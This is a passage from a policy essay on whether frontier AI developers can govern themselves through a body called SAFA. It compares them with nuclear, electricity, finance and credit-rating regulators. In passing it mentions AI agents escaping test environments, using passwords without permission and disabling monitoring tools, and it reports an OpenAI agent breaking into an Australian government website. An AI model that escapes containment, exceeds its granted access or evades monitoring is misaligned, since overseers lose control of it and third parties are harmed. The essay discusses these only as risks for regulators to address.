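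The Frontier Model Forum does not lobby, so it formally avoids API's conflict, but most of its directors handle policy or public affairs for their companies. SAFA could better separate lobbying from rule-writing by barring anyone who lobbies for a member from its board and drafting committees.

### Comparing the conditions

Five differences between these industries help to explain how their members behaved.

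| Condition | Chemicals in the 1990s | Nuclear power after 1979 | Offshore drilling before 2010 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders or peers can see a member's performance | Partly: public data on toxic emissions | Yes: peer inspections and comparable figures for every plant | Little | Partly: a few evaluators inside two companies |
| One member's failure hurts the others | Yes, through reputation | Yes, through reputation and shared insurance | Yes, but only after a very large accident | Uncertain for small accidents, likely for a catastrophe |
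| Expulsion is expensive | No | Yes, because insurance depends on membership | No | No |
| Members have little reason to compete on safety | No | Yes, at least until the late 1990s | No | No |
| Government can credibly step in | Partly | Yes | Rarely did | Weak in the United States, stronger in Europe |

Three industries are too few to show which of the five matters most, and nuclear power had all of them at once. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, the Tuck School of Business's summary of Andrew King's research, says effective programmes have impartial checks on compliance and outside pressure to discipline members, either from campaigners or from the threat of regulation. It adds that good programmes also need a forum where members can revise the rules. The chemical industry had the forum from the start and added outside checks in 2005, but its association still had little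 power over a member that performed badly.

Nuclear power and aviation are the more hopeful precedents. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) argue that industry consortia were key to improving safety in both. They believe voluntary initiatives can be useful for frontier AI too, by drawing on the companies' expertise and resources. But two of their seven recommendations are for national regulators, so they do not expect the consortia to manage alone. How well the precedents apply depends on whether AI companies share the conditions that made those consortia work.

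### What AI companies can see of one another

INPO can send one utility's engineers into another's control room because most American reactors follow a few basic designs and hold few commercial secrets. A Google engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn things worth billions of dollars to Google. AI developers will therefore have to rely on independent evaluators such as METR, which get access only if the developer agrees.

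INPO's grades also draw on common events that every plant records in the same way, such as emergency shutdowns. AI developers could report similar events without waiting for a valid test of the worst dangers. For example, they could report how many times per million tasks their agents leave a test environment, use a password without permission or switch off a monitoring tool. A rising rate at one company would give its peers something definite to ask about. The companies would first need common definitions, or the one that looked hardest for incidents would appear to be the most dangerous. King and Lenox had to consider whether members of Responsible Care similarly looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

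### Whether one company's accident hurts the rest

After Bhopal, the public blamed chemical companies in general. It is less clear that people would blame Google for an accident at OpenAI. A household in Philadelphia could not switch electricity suppliers over Peach Bottom, but a business that lost confidence in OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in could move to Anthropic within days, so a small accident may help a company's rivals.

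Government reactions may link AI companies' fortunes more closely than customer reactions do. OpenAI held back its new model after the US government froze Anthropic's in June. A disaster that killed many people would probably bring restrictions on every developer, just as the government suspended deepwater drilling for several months after the Deepwater Horizon spill. But fear of such a disaster may not change behaviour beforehand. Oil companies faced the same kind of risk before 2010 and still accepted standards that required little of them.

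Joint insurance would give developers a more immediate interest in each other's conduct. A mutual insurer could cover moderate losses and require SAFA membership as a condition of cover. That requirement would make expulsion expensive, which SAFA cannot do by itself. If OpenAI's accidents raised Anthropic's premiums, Anthropic would also have a reason to press OpenAI about its security. However, Google might not need the insurance, because it is rich enough to pay for most moderate losses itself.

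### When rivalry undermines a rule

In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), Thomas, a Harvard law student, argues that competition is the main obstacle to AI safety. He cites Anthropic, which dropped its guarantee about the safety of new models because, it said, unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He adds that OpenAI shortened its safety testing under similar pressure. A developer that tests for longer, he says, may lose the investors it needs to fund its next model.

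In 1979 most utilities were regional monopolies whose prices the states controlled, so they lost nothing by teaching a neighbour how to run a reactor. But competing firms can also be careful. From the late 1990s about half of American reactors passed to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. In 2014 the economist Catherine Hausman compared these reactors with the rest and found that safety did not get worse after the sales, and improved on some measures. These companies had even more reason than the monopolies to avoid breakdowns, and the NRC and INPO still monitored them.

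Airlines compete fiercely, but they have learned to share a great deal of safety information. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding, but United had warned only its own pilots. In 1976 NASA began to collect confidential reports of such mistakes for the whole industry. NASA removes names from the reports, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation.

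SAFA's proposed rules for reporting incidents could follow this design. A neutral office could receive the reports, remove anything that identifies the company and send the lessons to every developer within days. However, only a government can promise not to penalise a company for what it reports, and SAFA has no federal partner to make that promise. Without it, a developer's lawyers would advise the company to write down as little as possible.

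Rivalry is most damaging when a safety rule slows down what firms compete over. United loses no ticket sales by warning other airlines about a mountain, but a longer safety test delays an AI developer's next release. Thomas's solution is to require developers to join a self-regulatory organisation under a federal agency, as brokers must in finance.

### The threat behind the rule

Companies that refuse to join are a problem for voluntary programmes. *Policing pollution*, a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council on Responsible Care, suggests that most firms may comply voluntarily only if somebody forces the minority to comply. For SAFA, that minority would include Meta.

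According to Thomas, 80% of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if that slows progress, but SAFA has no government overseer to put pressure on developers. Executives at Philadelphia Electric ignored INPO for years even though they knew the NRC could close their plant. An AI executive who receives a bad report from SAFA will have less to fear than they did. The European Union can already fine developers of general-purpose models, so SAFA might have more influence by sharing its findings with the AI Office in Brussels than through anything it can do in Washington.

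The chemical industry's experience suggests that, without such pressure, SAFA's members will follow the rules that save them money or embarrassment. They will probably protect their models from theft, stop agents from escaping during tests and warn one another about new kinds of attack. They are likely to be much less willing to delay a profitable launch, or to block answers that a few people might misuse but thousands of paying researchers want.

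## How government backing makes private rules binding

A government can make a developer delay a profitable launch by attaching legal or financial consequences to failing a safety test that a private body has written. American governments back private rules in four main ways, and keep more control over the rule in some than in others.

### Four ways to back a private standard

Legislators and agencies often make a private standard binding by citing it in law. Many states adopted the boiler code this way, and federal regulations cite thousands of private standards. But a federal agency that cites a standard adopts one dated edition. If the private committee revises the text, the old edition remains the law until the agency goes through rulemaking again. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration still cites some editions from the 1960s. Citing a fixed edition stops a private committee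 from changing the law by itself, but it would suit AI badly. If an agency tried to adopt one of Hassabis's tests, it would probably still be reading public comments three months later, when the standards body replaced the test.

Governments can also buy only products that meet a standard. In 2007 President George W. Bush ordered federal agencies to choose at least 95% of their computers and similar equipment from EPEAT, a register of products that meet environmental standards written by an engineers' association. Apple withdrew its products from the register in July 2012. San Francisco officials said the city would stop buying Apple's computers, and the company put its products back on the register within days. SAFA has no comparable way to keep a member that wants to leave. But government purchasing has little effect on a developer with few government customers, and a company could sell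 officials a carefully tested model and everybody else a riskier one.

A third way is to let a company use its compliance as a defence in court. Since 2018, Ohio has let companies that suffer a data breach defend themselves against some lawsuits by showing that their security programmes reasonably followed a recognised framework, such as ISO's information security standards. Without such a law, American courts usually treat compliance with industry practice as evidence of care but not proof. In a 1932 case, two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A complete defence would prevent courts from reaching that conclusion. If SAFA wrote a weak test and passing it protected developers from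 lawsuits, they would have no legal reason to do more. California avoided this by making audits relevant but not conclusive in court.

The fourth way gives the government the most influence over the rule. A public agency supervises the private body, approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. FINRA, the model that SAFA's founders cite, works like this.

### How FINRA regulates brokers

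Congress created the system for brokers in 1938, and FINRA took over the work in 2007. Firms that sell securities to the American public must join FINRA. Thomas puts its budget at $1.3 billion, almost as large as the budget of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees FINRA.

FINRA drafts its own rules, but the SEC publishes any substantial change for comment and then decides whether to approve it. The SEC has 45 days to decide and can extend that to 240 for a difficult proposal. If it misses the deadline, the rule takes effect. Minor changes apply as soon as FINRA files them, and the SEC has 60 days to suspend them. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete them on its own initiative.

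Member firms elect seven of FINRA's governors, in separate contests for small, medium-sized and large firms, so that the biggest banks can't take all the industry's seats. Public governors outnumber industry governors, but the board appoints them itself, and investors have no vote.

If a firm breaks the rules, FINRA can fine it, make it repay customers, suspend it or expel it. Expulsion usually puts a brokerage out of business. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

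Critics think FINRA uses these powers too gently. Kahn quotes Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, who said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, about 6% of its revenue in the previous year, for harms that included misleading customers and failing to prevent outages. It was FINRA's largest penalty at the time. If a two-month delay to a new model would cost Aster $1 billion, it would gladly pay a fine like Robinhood's instead, but it would worry more about having the model suspended.

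FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, found that FINRA did not apply the label to any firm in the first year, although at least 13 seemed to deserve it. The rule partly explains this, because it lets a firm that crosses the danger threshold for the first time avoid the label by cutting staff. Some firms may have dismissed their worst brokers, but the public sees only the final labels, so it can't tell how often that happened.

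In response to charges of bias, FINRA says that public governors hold a majority on its board and that the SEC supervises it. It also says that it sets no target for income from fines and ignores fines when setting staff pay. In 2022 it removed the upper limit from its recommended fines for larger firms in many serious cases. These are reasonable answers, but they don't show that its penalties deter misconduct. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in 2019 that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found new work in the industry within a year.

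Government supervision has corrected at least one serious failure. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit on each trade high. FINRA's predecessor owned the market and policed the dealers, but had not stopped the practice. The SEC censured it and, as Thomas notes, required a more diverse board with seats for the public. Outside researchers had to find the problem, but a public agency could then change the private regulator against its members' wishes.

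### How electricity standards became compulsory

Utilities founded the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, three years after a blackout cut power to about 30 million people. NERC wrote voluntary standards for running the grid and relied on peer pressure to enforce them.

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. Three of its high-voltage lines then sagged into overgrown trees, and its operators did not realise what was happening. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. An official investigation found that FirstEnergy had broken several of NERC's standards, and its first recommendation was to make them compulsory. NERC had been asking Congress to do this since the late 1990s, but the bills had stalled in arguments over wider energy policy.

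In 2005 Congress told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to certify a private body to write and enforce compulsory standards, and FERC chose NERC. In 2007 FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC submitted and ordered improvements to 56 of those approved. NERC had spent decades writing and revising the underlying rules, so the government did not have to start from nothing.

Under NERC's long-standing procedure, anyone can propose a standard. A team of specialists drafts it, and NERC publishes the draft for comment. Voters belong to ten groups, including transmission owners, generators, large and small customers, and government bodies. Each group normally has equal weight once at least ten of its members vote, so ten large customers can count for as much as 300 transmission owners. If the draft wins two-thirds of the weighted vote, it goes to NERC's independent board of trustees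 and then to FERC.

FERC can approve a NERC standard or send it back, but can't rewrite it. It can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject by a deadline. After gunmen fired on an electrical substation in California in 2013, FERC gave NERC 90 days to write rules on physical security. NERC delivered them in 11 weeks, and FERC approved them six months later. So a private committee can work quickly when an agency sets the deadline, although the agency's own review adds time.

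The voting rule caused trouble when FERC ordered a standard that the industry disliked, because utilities and other companies that use the grid had enough votes to block it. In 2010 FERC told NERC to fix this. NERC gave its trustees the power to adopt a standard that FERC had ordered even if the members voted it down. The trustees first used this power in 2024, for a standard on keeping solar and wind plants connected during disturbances. An AI standards body would need a similar power, or its members could block a test that the government had asked for.

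The 2005 law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, a limit that rises with inflation. Florida Power & Light paid $25 million in 2009 after a 2008 blackout.

North America has not had a blackout as large as the one in 2003 since the standards became compulsory in 2007, and trees growing into major power lines now rarely cause outages. But huge blackouts were rare before then too, and there is no similar grid without compulsory standards to compare with. Most outages customers experience begin on local lines, which NERC doesn't regulate.

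The best evidence for compulsion may come from cold weather, a danger that the standards did not cover. After a cold spell froze power plants in Texas in February 2011, staff from FERC and NERC recommended that owners protect them against winter weather, and NERC published a voluntary guideline. In February 2021 a worse freeze shut down many plants, including some that had failed in 2011. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and the state counted 246 deaths from the storm. A compulsory standard took effect in 2023.

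### The constitutional limit

The US government can't hand its powers to a private body like SAFA. The Constitution gives federal power to Congress, the president and the courts, and the private nondelegation doctrine bars them from passing it to private parties. A private body may help a public agency as long as the agency stays in charge. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld a law under which coal producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission approved, rejected or changed them.

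A federal appeals court in Washington applied this limit to FINRA in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024). FINRA had decided to expel Alpine, a Utah brokerage, over unauthorised charges that included a $5,000 monthly account fee. While Alpine was appealing, FINRA accused it of continuing to break the rules and began a faster procedure that would have expelled it immediately. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the case. The SEC could have reversed the expulsion later, but by then Alpine would probably have gone out of business. The ruling was preliminary, and the court did not hold that FINRA as a whole was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025.

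Horse racing has tested the doctrine further. In 2020 Congress gave the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private non-profit, the job of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and track safety. Congress modelled the law on the system for brokers, according to *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the US government's position. Five of the authority's nine governors come from outside the industry, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises it.

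At first the FTC had to approve any proposed rule that was consistent with the law, and it could not change the authority's rules. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the law down because the FTC lacked the final say over the rules. Congress amended the law the next month, copying the language that lets the SEC rewrite FINRA's rules. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended rule-writing system have upheld it, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), a law firm's history of the dispute.

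Courts still disagree about whether the FTC has enough control over the racing authority's enforcement. The authority can investigate people, issue subpoenas and impose fines or suspensions. Anyone it punishes can ask an FTC judge, and then the FTC itself, to consider the case afresh. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and three other states, ruled in December 2025 that this review was enough supervision when combined with the FTC's power to rewrite the authority's rules on investigations. The Fifth Circuit (2026) disagreed in June, for the second time. It held that reviewing a case afterwards does not control what the authority does before the review, and noted that the SEC has powers over FINRA that the FTC lacks over the racing authority.

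| Private body | Supervisor | Power over its rules | Power over its enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | SEC | Approves them; can add to or delete them | Hears appeals; can enforce the rules itself, remove directors and end FINRA's registration |
| NERC | FERC | Approves them or sends them back; can order a new standard | Reviews penalties; can enforce the standards itself |
| Horseracing authority | FTC | Approves them; can add to or change them since 2022 | Hears appeals; can rewrite the enforcement rules |
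| SAFA, as reported | None | None | None |

Sauer and colleagues defend the racing law with the example of a jockey accused of striking a horse too often. The FTC can watch the same video of the race and decide for itself, so the authority has in effect only made a recommendation. This kind of review works less well for AI. If a private body wrongly stopped Aster from releasing a model, the agency could rerun the tests, but it could not return the customers Aster lost to rivals during the months of delay.

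The US government and the authority both asked the Supreme Court in August to review the Fifth Circuit's decision, and the government urged the justices to settle the question in that case. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* describes a brief in which the libertarian think tank urged the Court to go further. Cato argued that the authority's directors exercise federal power, so the president, a department head or a court should have appointed them. If the justices agreed, a board on which each AI company chose its own director could not make binding rules.

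The Supreme Court further complicated supervision in June 2026, when it struck down laws that protected the heads of independent agencies from dismissal by the president (*Trump v. Slaughter*). Somin (2026), in *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality*, asks whether opponents could now challenge the agencies' existence, since Congress meant them to be independent. Even if the agencies survive, a president could threaten to dismiss officials who approved an unwelcome safety rule. The nondelegation cases require a public agency to have the final say over a private body, and *Slaughter* gives the president more control over that agency.

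### What an AI body would need from Congress

SAFA lost its federal overseer when the draft executive order failed, and an order could not have given it all of FINRA's powers. Congress would have to pass a law requiring developers of the most capable models to join SAFA or at least obey its rules. The law would also have to name a supervising agency and let it approve, change and replace those rules. Congress has given FERC and the FTC roles similar to the SEC's, although Kahn describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit authority to oversee self-regulatory organisations.

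Under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, the agency would also need the power to enforce the rules itself, remove the body's directors and withdraw its recognition. Emergencies need a separate procedure because, after *Alpine*, a private body probably could not shut down a developer's main business months before the agency reviewed the decision. If the body tested a model and found a danger, it could instead recommend a halt, and a public official could sign the order the same day. Courts would be more likely to accept this arrangement, but the agency would need staff who could understand the evidence within hours.

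The law would also have to protect the companies from antitrust claims, since an agreement among competitors to delay their products can look like a cartel. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) suggests a precedent that regulators could follow without Congress. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department issued a joint statement that antitrust law should not block companies from sharing information about cyber threats. A similar statement could encourage AI companies to report incidents to one another, but it would not bind a court. Developers would want firmer protection before they agreed to hold back their most valuable products.

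Even membership fees must be set carefully. The horseracing authority based its charges partly on prize money, and Churchill Downs, which runs the Kentucky Derby, sued after it was billed roughly $2 million. A court ruled in April 2026 that the formula was arbitrary. Google and a start-up with one powerful model could similarly disagree over whether SAFA should base its fees on revenue or computing power.

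### Thomas's proposal and the objections

Thomas's 2026 proposal would supply most of these powers. Congress would create a new supervising agency, drawing on the expertise of the government's AI centre, CAISI. It would require companies above certain thresholds for computing power, revenue or research spending to join a self-regulatory organisation. The agency would recognise the Frontier Model Forum as that organisation. Each member would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors approved by the agency, and the companies' safety researchers would help write the rules.

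If a model scored above the threshold on a biological risk test, its developer would have to submit further results before release. If those results were inadequate, the developer would have to add safeguards or withhold the model. If it released the model anyway, the organisation could suspend the model and fine the developer, and the agency could sue if the organisation did nothing. As Thomas describes it, every developer would face the same test, so a careful one would not lose customers to a rival that skipped it.

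The obvious objection is that the companies would control the organisation. Thomas replies that they already influence policy through private lobbying, and that public comments and government review would make their influence easier to see. He is probably right, but the proposal would also give them votes. He doesn't say how many directors would be independent, and the Forum he wants to build on has no independent directors today. In *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, a short post introducing the article, he acknowledges that many governance details are still unspecified.

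Large companies might also write rules that keep out competitors. Thomas thinks this is less of a danger in AI than among small brokers, because building a frontier model already costs billions of dollars and compliance would add little. But a rule can exclude competitors without costing much. A requirement to monitor every use of a model would shut out developers who let people download their models, yet it would cost Google little. The agency would have to judge whether such a rule protected the public or the incumbents.

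Like FINRA, the organisation Thomas proposes could make some minor rule changes immediately, and he would include updates to test benchmarks among them. FINRA can safely change a filing form this way, but doing the same for benchmarks is risky because a new version of an AI test can change whether a model passes. The agency should therefore have to approve any change that makes the test easier to pass before that change takes effect.

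In April 2026, Thomas also called his plan the most politically viable path to regulation, because it offers safety advocates enforceable rules and offers companies uniform ones. The White House's draft order failed a few months later, which suggests that the coalition he describes was weaker than he thought.

### Australia's public regulator

Australia has chosen a more direct route and plans to make AI safeguards mandatory. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that held statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance system. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it sent a message to a general inbox that staff checked once a day. The information was not sensitive personal data, but the delay embarrassed OpenAI. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent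 safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that an OpenAI executive apologised to a parliamentary inquiry and said the company would support compulsory incident reporting.

On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would legislate safety rules for every frontier AI company operating in the country and create a regulator to enforce them. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Piper Alderman, lists the planned duties. Companies would have to secure their models during development and use, manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly and respond as the government updated the standards. Breaches would carry "significant penalties". The government is also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model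 from doing harm.

Under this plan, a developer that disliked a test could not leave the body that set it. An elected government would decide how much risk to accept, and voters could remove that government. But the plan doesn't yet specify which models count as frontier, how soon companies must report an incident or how large penalties will be. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reports that the government expects to introduce legislation in early 2027.

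Australia also has to find people who can evaluate the models. Officials want its AI Safety Institute to do this, but the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the qualified people were in the plan, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Companies also train most frontier models abroad. A parliamentary committee recommended embedding evaluators inside developers and letting those that train offshore meet the requirement through foreign safety institutes, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee also wants to bar regulators from penalising a company based on its compulsory incident reports, though they could still do so using evidence they found independently.

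A public regulator would still need private expertise. Australia could adopt a good SAFA test, just as FERC adopted many of NERC's old standards. But Australian officials would write the requirements, and companies would have to persuade them to make changes. Under Thomas's plan, industry would propose a rule and the agency would have to find a reason to reject or change it.

### Whether voluntary rules prepare for law or prevent it

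Voluntary rules have often become law, and NERC's standards are the clearest example. A smaller example in AI is California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Anthropic had voluntarily published the first such framework two years earlier, and other companies had since done the same. Legislators could see that the requirement was workable because companies were already doing it.

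Experience with voluntary schemes can also show why they are not enough. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' cooperation and has no legal power to demand access. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed this lack of power among ten gaps in the country's safeguards. The committee called for a law and a separate regulator that could pause dangerous training or block a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

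But these examples don't show that voluntary rules made the laws arrive sooner. Electricity standards became compulsory after a blackout, although NERC had asked for this years earlier. Australia published a voluntary AI safety standard in 2024, but it announced binding rules for frontier developers only after an AI agent had broken into its website. Some voluntary rules have also temporarily taken the place of stronger ones. American offshore drilling had a voluntary safety guide for 17 years, and the winter guideline for power plants did not protect Texas in 2021.

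Companies also seem to regulate themselves partly to avoid government regulation. In 2000 the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found that toxic emissions fell faster in American states where more people belonged to environmental groups. They interpreted this as companies responding to the threat of new laws. The public gained cleaner air, but the companies may have avoided stricter limits.

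The most direct evidence comes from experiments that Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz published in 2019. They described voluntary environmental programmes to American voters, activists and government officials, and asked what regulation they wanted. Even fairly modest programmes reduced support for strict government rules in all three groups. The survey was about the environment, and people might be harder to reassure about AI after a serious accident. But the result supports Hadfield and Freedman's worry that visible self-regulation can weaken the demand for law. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part, so Meta's absence could make SAFA less useful as a safety body but also less likely to discourage legislators from passing a law.

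## What happens when private rule-makers compete

Meta could not only stay out of SAFA but also back a rival body with easier tests. Some advocates of private rules would welcome a rival, because a standards body without competitors can become slow, expensive and too close to its founders. The Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*, an interview with Hadfield and Freedman, covers both the hope of a "race to the top" in AI safety and the fear that certifiers will race to the bottom. In finance, firms have chosen their own certifiers for decades, and the results have depended largely on whether the people who stood to lose money could spot a lenient one.

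### Two designs for a market in regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives the most detailed design. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate.) A government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators that can show they will achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which would write detailed rules, inspect its clients and, with the government's authorisation, fine them.

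Hadfield and Clark want a market mainly because it would attract investment. Companies spend billions on making AI more capable and very little on tools to control it, and Hadfield and Clark doubt that public agencies are suited to inventing such tools. A private regulator that learned to spot dangerous driving from a car's own data could win customers and raise money to improve its methods. Engineers might leave AI developers to start firms like this, bringing their knowledge of the models.

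*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. A developer that opts in would have to meet a private regulator's standards and undergo an annual audit. In return, people harmed when a customer misuses its models could not sue it. Ball compares this with the telephone system, where victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company. The developer would still be liable for harm from its own use of a model, for example if the model escaped during a test and defrauded people. It would lose its protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

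| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goals | Government, as measurable outcomes or general principles | The law aims to prevent injury and loss of property, and private regulators write the standards |
| Who licenses the regulators | Each government, for its own territory | A commission of officials and appointed members |
| Who chooses the regulator | The developer, which must hire one | The developer, which can also stay out |
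| What the developer gains | Access to the market, often to several countries through one regulator | Protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse |
| How a regulator loses its licence | By failing to achieve the required outcomes | By negligence, such as ignoring a developer's violations |

Ball proposes a penalty for developers that choose a lenient regulator. Suppose companies A and B both choose one, and B's model then causes a major harm. The commission could withdraw the regulator's licence, and A would lose its protection along with B. A therefore has a reason to avoid a regulator known to be lenient, even if A's own models are safe. Ball calls withdrawing the licence a "blunt instrument" and wants the commission to do it only for serious misconduct.

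### Shopping for a certifier

Economists call it forum shopping when a firm looks for the judge most likely to favour it. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, model it as a three-stage game. A sponsor, such as a company with a new technology, first chooses a certifier. The certifier studies the technology and decides whether to endorse it, sometimes demanding changes. Users then decide whether to adopt it. Certifiers differ in how far they favour the sponsor over the users. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve the technology, but its approval is more persuasive to users.

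Of the certifiers whose approval would persuade users, the sponsor does best to choose the one most biased in its favour, according to the summary of the result in Gill and Sgroi's *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer* (2011). Suppose a hospital is considering an AI model that could be worth anything from a loss of $6 million to a gain of $4 million, with every value equally likely. On average the hospital would lose $1 million, so it won't buy the model without some reassurance. A certifier that cared only about the hospital would approve the 40% of models that make the hospital better off.

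But the hospital will buy approved models as long as the average one at least breaks even. A certifier can meet that condition by rejecting only the models that would cost the hospital more than $4 million. The developer therefore chooses this more lenient certifier, which approves 80% of models, and half of the approved models leave the hospital worse off.

If the hospital were more sceptical, the developer would have to choose a stricter certifier. If every possible value were $2 million lower, the certifier would have to reject any model that would lose the hospital more than $2 million, and it would approve only 40% of models. In this theoretical model, users' doubts keep certifiers strict, so a developer with a trusted name can choose a more lenient one.

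Technology standards provide some evidence for this. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, by Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, found that sponsors with better technologies tended to take them to friendlier standards bodies, and that friendlier bodies demanded fewer concessions. These correlations fit the theory but don't prove that shopping for a friendly body caused them. Users in such markets are also often engineering companies that can judge a specification for themselves.

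Lerner and Tirole's result changes if the firm can adjust its price after the certifier's verdict. Gill and Sgroi show that a monopolist would then choose either the toughest test available or the softest. It would choose the toughest if buyers start out doubtful and know little about the product, because passing would let it charge much more, and the softest if buyers already know the product well. So an unknown AI company might seek out a demanding evaluator to build a reputation, while a company with hundreds of millions of users would gain less from doing so.

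In both models, the certifier has to persuade the people who use the product. *Certifying New Technologies* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) similarly concludes that a standards body is an effective certifier only if it gives enough weight to users' interests. A certifier's need to satisfy users does not protect somebody who catches a disease that another person made with an AI model's help.

### When buyers will pay for a stricter test

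Suppose Aster, the imaginary developer from earlier, can choose between two certifiers. The stricter one takes five weeks longer, which costs Aster $500 million at $100 million per week of delay. The extra testing would prevent an expected $800 million of harm, so it is worthwhile for society as a whole.

If Aster's customers bear all of that harm and know it, they will pay up to $800 million more for the better-tested model. Aster can charge them enough to cover the delay, and competition between certifiers then raises standards. But if customers bear only $80 million of the harm and bystanders the other $720 million, customers will pay at most $80 million more. Aster would lose $420 million by choosing the strict certifier, so it chooses the lenient one, and society is $300 million worse off.

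| Who bears the $800 million of harm | Aster's gain from the strict certifier | Aster's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Customers, who can see the difference between the certifiers | $300 million | Strict |
| Customers, who notice only half of the difference | −$100 million | Lenient |
| Customers $80 million, bystanders $720 million | −$420 million | Lenient |
| The same, but courts would make Aster pay 60% of the bystanders' losses | $12 million | Strict |

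Competition raises standards when the people who choose the certifier, or pay for the product, bear the harm and can see the certifier's quality. Their stake must also exceed the cost of the stricter test. In this example, customers and Aster together must face at least $500 million of the $800 million, or 62.5%, and recognise it.

The last row of the table shows a problem with Ball's plan. The threat of lawsuits is one of the few things that make a developer treat bystanders' losses as its own, and his plan would remove that threat when customers' misuse causes the harm. Ball replies that courts are unpredictable and that no company could pay for everything people do with a technology as general as intelligence. As a compromise, he also suggests ending full protection above a limit, such as $500 million of property damage. That would restore some of the incentive to prevent the largest disasters,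 though a developer could pay victims only until its money ran out.

Customers may also struggle to tell two certifiers apart. Even insurers, which employ experts to judge risk, cannot tell which models their clients use or whether the safety controls those clients describe exist, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. An ordinary business choosing between two chatbots will usually know less than an insurer.

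### Credit ratings before 2008

Lerner and Tirole include companies that issue securities among the sponsors who shop for approval. Credit ratings are the best-known example. A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for these judgements, but around 1970 the large agencies began charging the borrowers instead. By the 2000s, a bank that had bundled home loans into a security could ask several agencies how they would probably rate it, then hire the most generous.

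Moody's gave its highest grade, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. The US government's inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of those Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. In 2007, an analyst at its rival Standard & Poor's told a colleague that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

Investors bore large losses on these securities, so by Lerner and Tirole's reasoning they should have been sceptical. But they had trouble judging the ratings, because house prices had been rising for years and few of the securities had failed. Many investors also needed the grade more than the information, because American regulators had used ratings from recognised agencies since the 1970s to decide how much capital a financial firm must hold against a bond. A triple-A grade was therefore valuable even if it was wrong.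 Much of the damage also fell on people who had never bought a mortgage security, such as workers who lost their jobs in the recession.

Competition may not have caused the mistakes about mortgages, since most forecasters also underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices. A 2011 study of corporate bonds by the economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn avoids this problem. They found that as a third agency, Fitch, won more business in an industry, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings there, and their ratings became worse at predicting defaults.

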